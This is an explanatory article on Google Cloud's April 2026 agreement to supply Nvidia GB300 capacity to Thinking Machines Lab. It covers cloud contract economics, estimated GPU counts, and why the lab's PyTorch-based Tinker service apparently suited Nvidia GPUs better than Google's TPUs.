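# Google Cloud, Nvidia GPUs and the Thinking Machines Lab deal: how cloud providers compete for AI labs

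## How AI labs rent computing power

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company in San Francisco, rents most of the computers on which it trains and runs its models. On April 22, 2026, Google Cloud, Google's computing rental business, announced an agreement to supply the company with more of them. The machines named in the announcement use Nvidia chips (Google Cloud, 2026). Google has for years rented outside customers an AI chip of its own design, the tensor processing unit, but did not mention it in the announcement. Neither company appears to have explained the choice publicly, so any explanation is an inference.

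Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. That July the company raised about $2 billion in a seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares to investors, at a $12 billion valuation. eWeek's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* gives the same valuation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia and its rival AMD took part. The company launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Developers pay to use Tinker to adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The company also set out to be a frontier lab, one that trains large general-purpose models at or near the best level, and it released its own open-weight family, Inkling, in July 2026. Such work is expensive. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal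 with Thinking Machines* (2026) reports that TechCrunch's source put the Google agreement in the "single-digit billions," so the contract may well exceed the whole seed round.

### GPUs and TPUs

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, performs many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but neural networks need the same sort of bulk arithmetic, and Nvidia's GPUs became the general-purpose chip of the AI industry. Nvidia sells them to every hyperscaler (the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) and to smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, which specializes in AI. A lab that has written its software for Nvidia's GPUs can therefore ask several suppliers for a price. According to Nvidia, a Google Cloud customer can rent as little as one-eighth of a GPU. At the large end are racks such as the GB300 NVL72, in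 which 72 GPUs have such fast links that they can work as one machine. A4X Max, the product in the April agreement, is Google's name for the virtual machines it rents out on those racks.

The tensor processing unit (TPU) is a more specialized chip that Google designed for machine learning, especially for multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), which is most of the computation in a neural network. Google was using TPUs for its own projects by 2015 and opened them to outsiders in 2018, according to TechTarget's *tensor processing unit (TPU)*. For years afterward, outside customers could get TPUs only by renting them from Google's cloud.

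That changed in 2026. Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors that deliveries of TPU systems to customers' own data centers began in the second quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. By late October, Google had also agreed with Oracle and Crux AI, an AI infrastructure provider, to offer TPU systems to their customers, as Haranas reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (2026). Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, counted more than 100 "significant TPU customers" by then. This wider distribution had barely started when Thinking Machines signed in April. A lab that chose TPUs that month was in practice also choosing Google's cloud, whereas a lab that chose GPUs could still move its software to a competitor.

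Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists both TPUs and GPUs under the AI infrastructure that Google Cloud sells, so Google earns money whichever type of chip a lab rents.

### What labs do with the chips

AI labs create models through training, in which a computer repeatedly shows a model examples, measures its errors and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to exchange results constantly.

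Inference means running the trained model for users. Each request needs much less computing power than a training run, but requests arrive at all hours and users dislike waiting. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes smaller sites close to customers for inference and larger ones for training, where short network delays matter less.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples, such as a company's legal documents. It needs far less computing power than training from scratch. Tinker adds small sets of extra parameters, which SiliconANGLE calls add-ons, to an existing model and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

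In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the attempts. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, or "weights," to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The method combines the two kinds of work above, since producing the attempts is inference and adjusting the weights is training. After each round, the chips that generate attempts must receive the new weights, which for a large model means moving a lot of data. Google Cloud singled out these transfers when it described what its network does for Thinking Machines.

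An AI lab's need for computing power can change from month to month as a training run ends, a product becomes popular, or an experiment fails in its first week. Suppliers have to order chips and arrange for electricity long before anyone uses them. Most of the contract terms in this business are a response to that mismatch.

### From hourly rental to ownership

The simplest way to rent computing power is on demand. The customer starts a machine, stops it when finished, and pays for the time it ran. This suits a small team running an experiment but not a frontier lab, because the provider doesn't guarantee that several thousand linked GPUs will be free when the lab needs them.

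When a customer reserves capacity, the cloud provider sets aside particular machines for a particular period, and the customer agrees to pay for that period. A reservation that lasts several years is called a compute commitment, a contract to buy a set amount of computing over that time. Most of CoreWeave's customers buy this way, though the company also sells on demand. At the end of 2025, its committed contracts had an average length of about five years, weighted by size.

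Long contracts keep a supplier's machines in use and also help it borrow money. CoreWeave funds most of its infrastructure with loans backed by customers' contracts, so a signed commitment helps finance the data center that will serve that customer. Because the loans depend on these contracts, the contracts have to be hard to cancel. This financing is one reason a cloud provider may prefer a five-year commitment from a young lab to higher hourly prices from a series of short-term customers.

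A lab can also lease or buy hardware and install it in a data center that it owns or rents. It then controls the machines, but it bears the risk that a better chip will come out while it is still paying for the old one. Cloud providers also rent data centers, so a lab that rents from Google may be using a building that Google rents from someone else. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet begun, according to its quarterly filing of October 2026.

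### Dollars, GPU-hours and gigawatts

Companies announce these contracts in at least three units, and converting between them takes guesswork.

A deal's dollar value, the obvious measure of its size, is a poor guide to how much computing the customer gets unless the price per chip and the length of the contract are also known. The figure can cover storage, networking, databases and support as well as chips.

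A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running for a year come to 8.76 million GPU-hours. How much computing a GPU-hour provides depends on the chip. Google Cloud reported that in early tests, Thinking Machines trained and served models twice as fast on the GB300 machines as on GPUs of the previous generation. This suggests that, for this lab's software, the new chip did about as much in one hour as the old one did in two. Other customers' programs might gain more or less, and the figure comes from the seller.

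Gigawatts measure the electric power that a data center can draw. Suppliers like the unit because they often run short of power, and because it is meaningful even before anyone knows which chips will fill the building. Thinking Machines' March 2026 agreement with Nvidia, for example, covers a gigawatt of a future chip generation. But gigawatts don't measure computing power directly, because newer chips do more work per gigawatt and part of the power goes to cooling. Contracted power may also not be in use yet. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts and was running a little over 0.85.

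CoreWeave's 2025 results still allow a rough conversion between dollars and power. The company took in $5.1 billion that year while its active power grew from about 360 to 850 megawatts. If growth was steady, active power averaged about 600 megawatts, so revenue was about $8 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, a $5 billion contract would buy around 200 megawatts for three years. The estimate could easily be off by half in either direction, since prices differ between clouds and some of CoreWeave's machines will have drawn power before they brought in revenue. Even so, a gigawatt rented for several years would cost far more than "single-digit billions," which would pay for little more than one year at most.

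### Take-or-pay and backlog

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for its reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. For example, a lab that reserves 1,000 GPUs for a year at a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour owes $26.3 million. If it uses the chips only half the time, it owes the same amount, so each GPU-hour it uses costs $6. If the same GPUs cost $5 an hour on demand, the reservation saves money only if the lab uses them more than 60% of the time (the reserved price divided by the on-demand price). An established lab with a queue of experiments and millions of users easily exceeds that level, but a new lab has to guess how much it will use the chips.

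A cloud provider counts what a lab has committed to spend as backlog, which is revenue under contract but not yet earned. If a lab signs for $3 billion over three years and the provider delivers $1 billion worth of computing power in the first year, $2 billion of backlog remains.

CoreWeave's backlog rose from $30 billion to $55.6 billion in a single quarter of 2025, an increase Fortune (2025) attributed to contracts with Meta, OpenAI and Poolside, a French AI start-up. A year later the backlog was about $132.5 billion, against quarterly revenue of $3.66 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). At that rate, CoreWeave would need nine years to deliver what it has sold. Its contracts averaged only five years at the end of 2025, so it has to open new data centers fast enough to fulfill them. CoreWeave defines backlog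 as subject to its meeting its delivery and service obligations, and revenue is delayed if a data center opens late.

Alphabet's backlog was larger still in October 2026, at $567.7 billion. That is about four and a half years of Google Cloud's revenue at the third-quarter rate, though the backlog covers all of Alphabet and is mostly, not entirely, from the cloud business. Alphabet and CoreWeave count backlog slightly differently. Alphabet leaves out contracts that customers can cancel and those with an original term of a year or less. CoreWeave takes the stricter accounting measure and adds its estimates of further revenue under committed contracts, which raised its total from $60.7 billion to $66.8 billion at the end of 2025.

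Backlog is also an imperfect measure of outside demand. Alphabet's total includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, which Rijo identifies as a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. The value of a backlog depends on whether customers can pay. One customer accounted for 85% of CoreWeave's backlog at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, no customer accounted for more than 35%, so the risk was more spread out but still present.

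### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when the money, time and software rewriting needed to change supplier keep a customer from leaving. For example, a lab might have two years left on a take-or-pay contract when a rival cloud offers the same chips for 20% less. The lab stays because if it switched, it would have to pay both suppliers.

Contractual lock-in is easy to see and ends on a known date, and it does not stop a lab from adding suppliers. OpenAI has a large contract with CoreWeave but also runs some of ChatGPT's inference on Google Cloud. Nvidia lists both OpenAI and Thinking Machines as users of GB300 systems there. Because both clouds rent out Nvidia's chips, much of the same software can run on either one.

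Software also ties a lab to the chips it uses, and this tie can outlast the contract. Programs for TPUs must go through a compiler called XLA, which turns a model's mathematics into instructions for the chip. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* advises against TPUs for neural networks with custom operations in the main training loop. A lab whose engineers have written many such operations for GPUs would have to replace them, test the replacements and find out why the results had changed slightly. A lab that has tuned everything for TPUs would face similar work if it switched to GPUs.

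Many clouds also charge customers egress fees to move their data out. CoreWeave advertises a program that can reduce or eliminate these fees for customers who move to it, which suggests that the fees deter some customers from switching. Transfer time is less of an obstacle. At 100 gigabits per second, one of the link speeds CoreWeave offers, moving ten petabytes would take a little over nine days. The effect of staff habits is harder to quantify. Engineers learn one cloud's tools, write scripts around them and come to know how they fail, and much of that knowledge is useless with a new supplier.

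Thinking Machines already had such ties to Google Cloud before it signed in April 2026, having worked with it since 2025. By the time of the announcement, the lab was using Google's storage, its Spanner database and its managed version of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The GPUs were the most portable part of the arrangement. Kubernetes would also be fairly easy to move, since CoreWeave and others offer managed versions, but the lab would have to replace Spanner, which is Google's own product.

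## The April 2026 agreement between Google Cloud and Thinking Machines Lab

Google Cloud announced the agreement at Cloud Next, its conference in Las Vegas. The contract expanded an arrangement from 2025, and Thinking Machines had already tested the GB300 machines. Google Cloud said the new capacity was for research, platform development and training frontier models. Nvidia was more specific in a post about Cloud Next, saying that the lab was scaling up Tinker on these machines. The lab therefore probably uses the capacity for both its own models and its customers' work, in unknown proportions.

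### Stated, reported and undisclosed terms

Neither company published a price. TechCrunch put the deal in the "single-digit billions", which could mean anything from $1 billion to just under $10 billion. TechCrunch had one source according to SiliconANGLE and several according to eWeek. Both outlets were repeating TechCrunch's report, so their articles don't independently confirm the figure.

The companies also did not disclose how long the contract runs, how much the lab must spend, how many chips it gets or what leaving early would cost. According to Google Cloud's documentation, customers get A4X Max machines by reserving blocks of them in advance, and can earn discounts by committing to a set amount of hardware. Google also offers looser terms for machines with the older Nvidia B200, including "spot" machines that it can take back at short notice. Thinking Machines has therefore very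 probably reserved its capacity, although a customer of this size may have negotiated its own terms.

Neither company described the agreement as exclusive, and the lab has since bought capacity elsewhere. In September 2026 it signed a contract worth $65 million a year with Crusoe, a smaller AI cloud, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe подписала соглашение с Thinking Machines Lab на $65 млн* (2026). Crusoe will run inference for several models, including Inkling. The contract is small next to Google's, since even $1 billion spread over five years would be $200 million a year, about three times as much.

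Google did not mention TPUs in the announcement. eWeek noted that it was promoting new ones at about the same time, with separate designs for training and inference. The contract could still include TPUs. The agreement covers AI Hypercomputer, Google's name for its combination of AI hardware, software and payment options, and the companies have not released the contract's text.

Six weeks earlier, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) had announced a plan to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, starting in early 2027. Google introduced Vera Rubin machines, called A5X, at Cloud Next, but did not say whether it would host any of the lab's planned capacity. Google had begun shipping GB300 machines in October 2025, according to *Expanding our NVIDIA partnership* (Lohmeyer, 2025), so the lab could train on those in the meantime.

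### From four GPUs to a cluster

The smallest unit of A4X Max is a machine with four GPUs and two ordinary processors (CPUs). Google called these machines "VMs" (virtual machines) in its announcement, but according to Google Cloud's documentation, A4X Max comes only as "bare metal," meaning the customer's software runs directly on the computer, without the usual layer of Google software in between.

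Each GPU has about 279 gigabytes of memory, so one machine has about 1.1 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would not fit on one machine because the parameters alone need two terabytes. Training takes several times more memory, because the GPUs must also store the intermediate results used to calculate each adjustment to the parameters.

Each rack has 18 machines, with 72 GPUs and about 20 terabytes of GPU memory in total. Nvidia's NVLink connections let each GPU exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others. That adds up to 72 × 1.8 = 129.6 terabytes per second, which Nvidia rounds to 130 in its specification. SiliconANGLE gives the figure as 130 terabits, which is one-eighth of the correct figure because a byte is eight bits.

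That error would hide the main reason to rent such a rack, which is the fast connection between its GPUs. The NVLink figure counts traffic in both directions, so each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to others in its rack. It can send only 100 gigabytes per second to GPUs in other racks, based on its quarter share of the machine's 3,200 gigabits per second. The connection inside the rack is therefore nine times as fast. If the NVLink figure were 130 terabits per second, that connection would be barely faster than the network outside.

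Engineers can use this difference by keeping the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one rack. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each piece of text passes through only a few of many specialized subnetworks, or "experts." The experts sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs have to send data back and forth throughout the calculation.

Data bound for another rack travels over Jupiter, Google's data center network. A technique called RoCE lets one machine's network card write directly to another machine's memory, skipping several steps of ordinary network processing. Google also arranges the connections in "rails," dedicated links that reduce the number of network devices between GPUs. Separate Google-designed cards, called Titanium, handle traffic to storage and other services. Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, wrote that clusters built this way can grow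 to tens of thousands of GPUs. The lab's reinforcement learning also uses this network to transfer model weights.

Adding racks still brings diminishing returns. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) includes figures from CoreWeave, which used GB300 racks to train DeepSeek-V3 to a set quality. Training this mixture-of-experts model, which has 671 billion parameters, took 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. Four times as many GPUs gave only 2.7 times the speed, though CoreWeave calls this "near-linear." The test covers a tiny part of a real training run, and CoreWeave uses Nvidia's networking equipment instead of Jupiter, so the lab's results on Google Cloud may be better or worse. Google entered the same test with Nvidia racks but gave no times in its accompanying statement.

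### Google's services during a training run

Thinking Machines uses five Google services besides the GPUs. Google Kubernetes Engine starts the lab's programs on the right machines and restarts them when they stop. On A4X Max, it can pair each program with the GPU and network card that have the best connection to each other.

Cluster Director sets up the machines, places jobs so that GPUs working together are near each other, and looks for failed or slow hardware. A slow GPU can be almost as harmful as a broken one, because in many large training runs every GPU has to finish a step before any can start the next. Failures are also common at this scale. If each GPU failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have five or six failures a day. Myle Ott, a founding researcher at Thinking Machines, said Cluster Director's automatic repairs let the lab concentrate on Tinker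 and reinforcement learning. His endorsement appeared in Google Cloud's press release, and neither company published downtime figures.

Cloud Storage holds large files, which in a training run are typically the training examples and the checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model). Anywhere Cache keeps copies of frequently used files close to the machines that read them, so that expensive GPUs spend less time idle while data loads. The lab has added its own cache on the individual machines.

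Spanner is a database that keeps records consistent when many programs change them at once. The lab uses it for what Google Cloud calls "transactional metadata," which presumably includes records of which checkpoint belongs to which job or Tinker customer.

When a machine fails, the training software typically loads the latest checkpoint onto working machines and continues from there. The run loses whatever it did after that checkpoint, so a lab that saves once an hour loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. Google also stops and restarts A4X Max machines for planned maintenance, usually no more than once every 90 days and with 90 days' notice. A run that lasts several months will probably have at least one such stop.

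### Twice as fast as what?

Google reported that the lab's speeds had doubled on the GB300 compared with "prior generation GPUs", but did not name the older chip. Nvidia repeated the claim in *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* in June 2026, also without naming the chip. It could be the GB200, the previous version of Blackwell, or the H100 or H200, from the Hopper generation before that.

In MLPerf Training, the set of tests in which CoreWeave timed DeepSeek-V3, companies train the same models to the same quality and submit their times to MLCommons, the industry consortium in charge. In the June 2026 round, GB300 racks trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of GB200 GPUs, according to Nvidia. Since that is the best case, it would be surprising if the hardware alone doubled the GB200's speed.

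Better software could make up the difference. In three months, Nvidia raised the GB300's training speed on DeepSeek-V3 by 27%, from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU, without changing the chip. Combined with a 1.6-fold improvement from hardware, a gain of that size would double the speed. An earlier MLPerf comparison also combined hardware and software gains. In the November 2025 round, the GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast as the GB200, but Nvidia was using the GB200's time from the previous round, which ran on older software.

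The GB300's advantage over the GB200 also depends on the number format the lab uses. The GB300 can do 50% more arithmetic per second in FP4, a format that uses four bits per number. In the more precise 8-bit and 16-bit formats, the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. A lab that trains in those formats would benefit mainly from the GB300's larger memory and, on Google Cloud, from a network with twice the bandwidth. For serving models at large scale in FP4, Google's documentation forecasts a 20–40% gain over the GB200, which is less than its announcement suggested.

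The doubling looks low if the older chips were H100s, because Lohmeyer advertised four times the training and serving performance of Google's H100 machines. Thinking Machines may not yet have adapted its software to the new chips when it ran the tests. Google may also have been comparing whole machines. Its largest H100 machines have eight GPUs and an A4X Max machine has four, so twice the speed per machine would be four times the speed per GPU.

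The doubling is therefore believable, but it doesn't show how much the chip itself contributed. Twice the speed also doesn't mean half the cost, because newer chips can rent for more. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that around the time of the deal, the B200, a close relative of the GPU in the GB300, rented for $4.95 an hour, compared with $3.15 for the H200. If a GB300 GPU had cost the same as a B200 and worked twice as fast as an H200, each unit of work would have been about 21% cheaper. At early March prices, $2.31 for the B200 and $2.03 for the H200, it would have been 43% cheaper.

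### How many GPUs the money might buy

A simple formula turns the reported value into a number of chips:

GPUs = contract value ÷ (price per GPU-hour × hours in the contract)

If the lab pays $3 billion over three years at $4 per GPU-hour, the contract would buy about 28,500 GPUs, or nearly 400 racks. Three years have 26,280 hours, so each GPU would cost $105,120. All three inputs are assumptions. The table keeps the contract's value and length the same but replaces the $4 with prices from 2026.

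| Price per GPU-hour | Where the price comes from | GPUs | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | Illustrative assumption | 28,500 | 396 |
| $4.95 | B200 price that Tunguz quoted around the time of the deal | 23,100 | 320 |
| $5.45 | November median for the newest GPUs, from Sarı | 20,900 | 291 |
| $11.46 | Google's contract with SpaceX, calculated from Tech Times | 10,000 | 138 |

The $4.95 price is closest to the date of the agreement, but the B200's price had more than doubled in six weeks, so a contract negotiated in early March might have been much cheaper. The $5.45 price is the most recent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives it as the median of cloud providers' advertised on-demand prices for a group of GPUs. The group includes the B300, the GPU inside the GB300 racks, but also the RTX 5090, a much cheaper gaming card that probably pulls the median down. However, customers who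 commit for years usually pay less than the on-demand price.

The last price comes from a large negotiated contract in which Google is the customer. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 to use about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That works out at $11.46 per chip per hour, more than twice the other prices. The payment may cover more than the chips, or Google may have agreed to pay extra to get a lot of capacity quickly. This price is a poor guide to what Thinking Machines pays, but it shows how much privately negotiated prices can differ from advertised ones.

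Uncertainty about the contract's value affects the estimated number of GPUs even more than the price does. At $4 per GPU-hour over three years, $1 billion would buy about 9,500 GPUs and $9 billion about 85,600. Over five years, the same money would buy 40% fewer GPUs. Any spending on Google's other services would lower all these counts.

Even so, the calculation allows a rough comparison between the April agreement and the lab's plans for Vera Rubin. A GB300 GPU can draw up to 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis, so 28,500 of them would need about 40 megawatts, or perhaps 80 if CPUs, networking and cooling doubled the total. An estimate based on CoreWeave's revenue per gigawatt is higher, at about 125 megawatts. By either method, a $3 billion contract would supply no more than about an eighth of the gigawatt that Thinking Machines plans to deploy with Nvidia.

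## How Thinking Machines' work suits Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs

The evidence suggests that Thinking Machines' software suited Nvidia GPUs better than TPUs, which may be why the lab rented GPUs. In April 2026, a lab that used PyTorch, the most common framework for building neural networks, needed a lot of effort to move its software to TPUs, though Google has since made that easier. The evidence doesn't show that the lab's work itself runs better on GPUs, since Google and other companies train and run similar models on TPUs.

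### How Tinker works

Tinker's customers write a training program that runs on an ordinary computer without a GPU. The program sends instructions over the internet to Thinking Machines, which does the heavy computation on its rented GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* describes a typical reinforcement learning job. A law firm that wants a model to find errors in contracts, for example, could go through these steps:

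1. The firm's program sends a batch of contracts with the `sample` command. Tinker's GPUs run the model and return its answers.
2. The program scores the answers, perhaps by comparing them with errors that lawyers have marked. It sends the scored answers back with `forward_backward`, and the GPUs calculate how a change in each trainable parameter would affect the results.
3. The `optim_step` command uses those calculations to adjust the parameters.
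4. The program gives the sampling GPUs a copy of the new parameters and starts on the next batch. Now and then it also uses `save_state` to store its progress.

Tinker trains only a small add-on to the model, using a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Much of a neural network's work is multiplying data by large matrices. LoRA keeps each such matrix W fixed and uses W + BA in its place, training only B, a tall, narrow matrix, and A, a short, wide one. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains 67 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, they contain 524,288 in total, about 0.8% as many. The product BA can't represent every possible change to W, but Thinking Machines Lab believes that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many purposes, especially reinforcement learning.

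Because the original model never changes, many customers can share one copy of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* describes pools of machines that train several customers' add-ons, or "adapters," at the same time. Sharing saves a great deal of memory. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, which take up about 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each. Separate copies for 50 customers would take up nearly 98 terabytes, almost as much GPU memory as five GB300 racks have. With a shared copy, the 50 customers would need 1.95 terabytes for the model and about 0.8 terabytes for their adapters, if each adapter is 0.8% of the model's size.

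None of this requires an Nvidia chip. Nearly all of the computation is matrix multiplication, which Google designed TPUs to do, and 11 Ironwood TPUs (the generation before Google's newest) together have enough memory for Inkling's parameters.

The variety of jobs is more of a problem. XLA, the compiler for TPUs, usually compiles a program for data of one size and may have to compile it again for data of another. Tinker's customers send texts of all lengths, at unpredictable times, for adapters of various sizes. Engineers usually deal with this by padding the data to a few standard lengths, which wastes some of the chip's work. Padding a text of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 8,192 would waste 39% of it. Packing short texts together can reduce the waste, so the variety of jobs makes a service like Tinker harder to build on TPUs but doesn't rule it out.

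### Which models have code for TPUs

In spring 2026, Tinker offered Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models from China, Meta's Llama, and OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup*. Customers have also used Tinker to train Nvidia's Nemotron models, and Inkling joined the service in July. For each model family, the lab needs software that generates answers and software that trains adapters. It has both for GPUs, since Tinker runs on them.

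Ready-made software for TPUs was patchier. SGLang is a popular open-source program for running language models. At the end of July 2026, LMSYS (2026) listed the main model families that SGLang could run on TPUs, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, another Chinese family. The list did not include gpt-oss, Nemotron or Inkling, but it may have been incomplete. A rival program, vLLM, has a TPU version that can run models written in PyTorch without changes to their code.

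The model families that LMSYS did not list for TPUs matter to Tinker's business. Tinker's website names the model used in 14 customer projects. Six used gpt-oss and two used Nemotron, so more than half relied on the unlisted families. The lab chose these examples for marketing, and they may not be typical, but gpt-oss is clearly not a minor part of the service.

A fine-tuning service also has to add new models quickly, and Nvidia had a clear advantage here. For example, Inkling worked with SGLang, vLLM and two other widely used programs on the day of its release, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) recommends only Nvidia hardware, such as eight B300 GPUs or 16 H200s for the full-precision version. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026) gives speeds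 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for which SGLang's developers had written optimizations.

Even on Nvidia's chips, a new model takes work to set up. Nvidia's *Inkling NVFP4* provides ready-made settings for running Inkling on GB300s, but these support only text. Customers who want to give the model images or audio have to use the settings for the older B200.

According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, Google's newer PyTorch software should bring TPUs closer to the "day-zero" support that Nvidia GPUs have, where new models run on the day they are released, because developers will be able to reuse a model's original code. This implies that a lab offering Tinker on TPUs in April would have had to do more of the work of adapting models itself or make its customers wait.

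### Copying weights between chips

Thinking Machines uses reinforcement learning for Tinker's customers and its own models, so it often has to copy new weights to the chips that generate answers. The company says it generated more than 30 million attempts at tasks while training Inkling.

The simplest arrangement wastes a lot of time because the training chips wait for the last answer in a batch, which may be much longer than the others, and then the generating chips wait for new weights. Thinking Machines trained Inkling with asynchronous reinforcement learning, in which both groups of chips keep working. Some answers then come from weights that are a few updates old. If those weights are too old, the model learns from mistakes it no longer makes, so copying new weights to the generating chips quickly helps.

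The time it takes to copy the weights is easy to estimate:

time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ network speed

Copying Inkling's 1.95 terabytes of weights over one A4X Max GPU's 800-gigabit link to other racks, which carries 100 gigabytes per second, would take 19.5 seconds. If all 72 GPUs in a rack each sent a different part, the copy would take about 0.27 seconds. If the weights changed every five minutes and every chip had to stop for the copy, the slower transfer would waste more than 6% of the time and the faster one about 0.1%. These are best-case figures, because the two groups of chips often divide the model differently, so the software has to rearrange the weights on the way, and each group that generates answers needs its own copy.

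LoRA makes the problem much smaller. An adapter that is 1% of Inkling's size takes up 19.5 gigabytes, so even a single link could carry it in 0.2 seconds. Network speed therefore matters more when the lab retrains all the weights of its own models than it does for customers' adapters.

TPUs can also do this quickly. Google's new Virgo network connects more than 134,000 of its TPU 8t chips, and the two halves of the network can exchange 47 petabits per second, according to StorageReview. That is about 700 gigabits per second for each pair of chips, or 350 each way if the figure counts both directions. At those speeds, 72 chips could send Inkling's weights in 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. StorageReview also reports that Virgo gives each chip up to four times the bandwidth of the previous generation, so Ironwood might take 1 to 2.5 seconds. That is slower than the GB300 but easily fast enough for a lab.

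Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes another new chip, the TPU 8i, as optimized for inference and reinforcement learning. A lab could in principle update weights on GPUs and generate answers on TPUs, but it would have to maintain two versions of the model's software. The two kinds of chip would also round numbers slightly differently, so they would compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer. Reinforcement learning uses those probabilities to calculate how much to change the weights, and small differences can make the training unstable. Using one kind of chip for both jobs is simpler for a young lab.

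### PyTorch, CUDA and the lab's engineers

Facebook, now Meta, began developing PyTorch in 2016 and released it in 2017. Researchers use it to describe a model in the programming language Python. When the model runs on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch passes the work to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers have spent years writing fast CUDA routines, or "kernels," for common operations. Google's counterpart to PyTorch is JAX, which passes its work to XLA.

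PyTorch normally runs in "eager" mode, executing each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a researcher can stop the program halfway, look at a number and change the next line. JAX users usually have XLA compile a large part of the calculation in advance. Compiling takes time and makes errors harder to trace, but it lets XLA schedule the chip's work more efficiently. PyTorch can also compile programs, but its users can wait until the model works.

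Since 2020, Google has offered a bridge called PyTorch/XLA, but it didn't work very well. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, explains that developers had to change their code to mark the parts to compile, that compiling was very slow, and that there was no eager mode. The bridge also fell behind as PyTorch added new ways to divide a model among many chips, which a lab training a trillion-parameter model needs. Lee Howes, an engineering lead at Google, told users that "getting access through PyTorch has always been difficult," as quoted by The Stack.

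Google began work on a replacement, TorchTPU, in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) described the software publicly on April 7, 2026, 15 days before Google announced the Thinking Machines agreement. The software itself was not yet public. A PyTorch note dated May 6 still described its release as upcoming, and in early September it was in a private test. Google may have offered early access to a customer about to spend billions of dollars, but the lab would then have depended on unfinished software.

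Thinking Machines probably built its training system on PyTorch, since its engineers include people who helped develop it. Soumith Chintala, who became the lab's chief technology officer in January 2026, co-created PyTorch at Meta. Myle Ott, who praised Google's cluster software in the April announcement, was a lead developer of fairseq, a PyTorch toolkit for training language models. Ott also helped develop FSDP, a method of splitting a model's parameters among many GPUs that later became part of PyTorch. This evidence is indirect because Tinker's server software is private.

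However, Chintala was still at Meta when its PyTorch team began working with Google on TorchTPU, and so probably knew that better PyTorch support for TPUs was coming. The lab's leaders are therefore unlikely to have passed over TPUs out of ignorance, and may have been unusually well placed to judge how long the new software would take.

Google released TorchTPU's code on October 20, 2026. According to Simpson, developers can now move many PyTorch programs to TPUs by replacing "cuda" with "tpu" where the program chooses its chip. TorchTPU's developers tested the 5,000 most downloaded models, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use TorchTPU for training and inference.

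Simpson warns, however, that the one-word change won't give a program the TPU's full speed, because its developers may have chosen its matrix sizes, and the way it splits the matrices, to suit a GPU. Some models may need a new design or custom kernels, according to EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026). Developers can write these kernels for TorchTPU, but they can't reuse their CUDA kernels unchanged.

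Google has tested training with TorchTPU on up to 8,000 Ironwood chips, according to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). It has also connected TPUs to VeRL, an open-source program for reinforcement learning. A lab choosing chips today would therefore find working versions of most of the tools it needs, which Google had only promised in a blog post in April.

### GB300 and TPU specifications

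When Thinking Machines signed, the newest TPU it could rent was Ironwood, from 2025. Google announced two successors, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference, at the same conference as the agreement, but Vahdat described them as "coming soon" in *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

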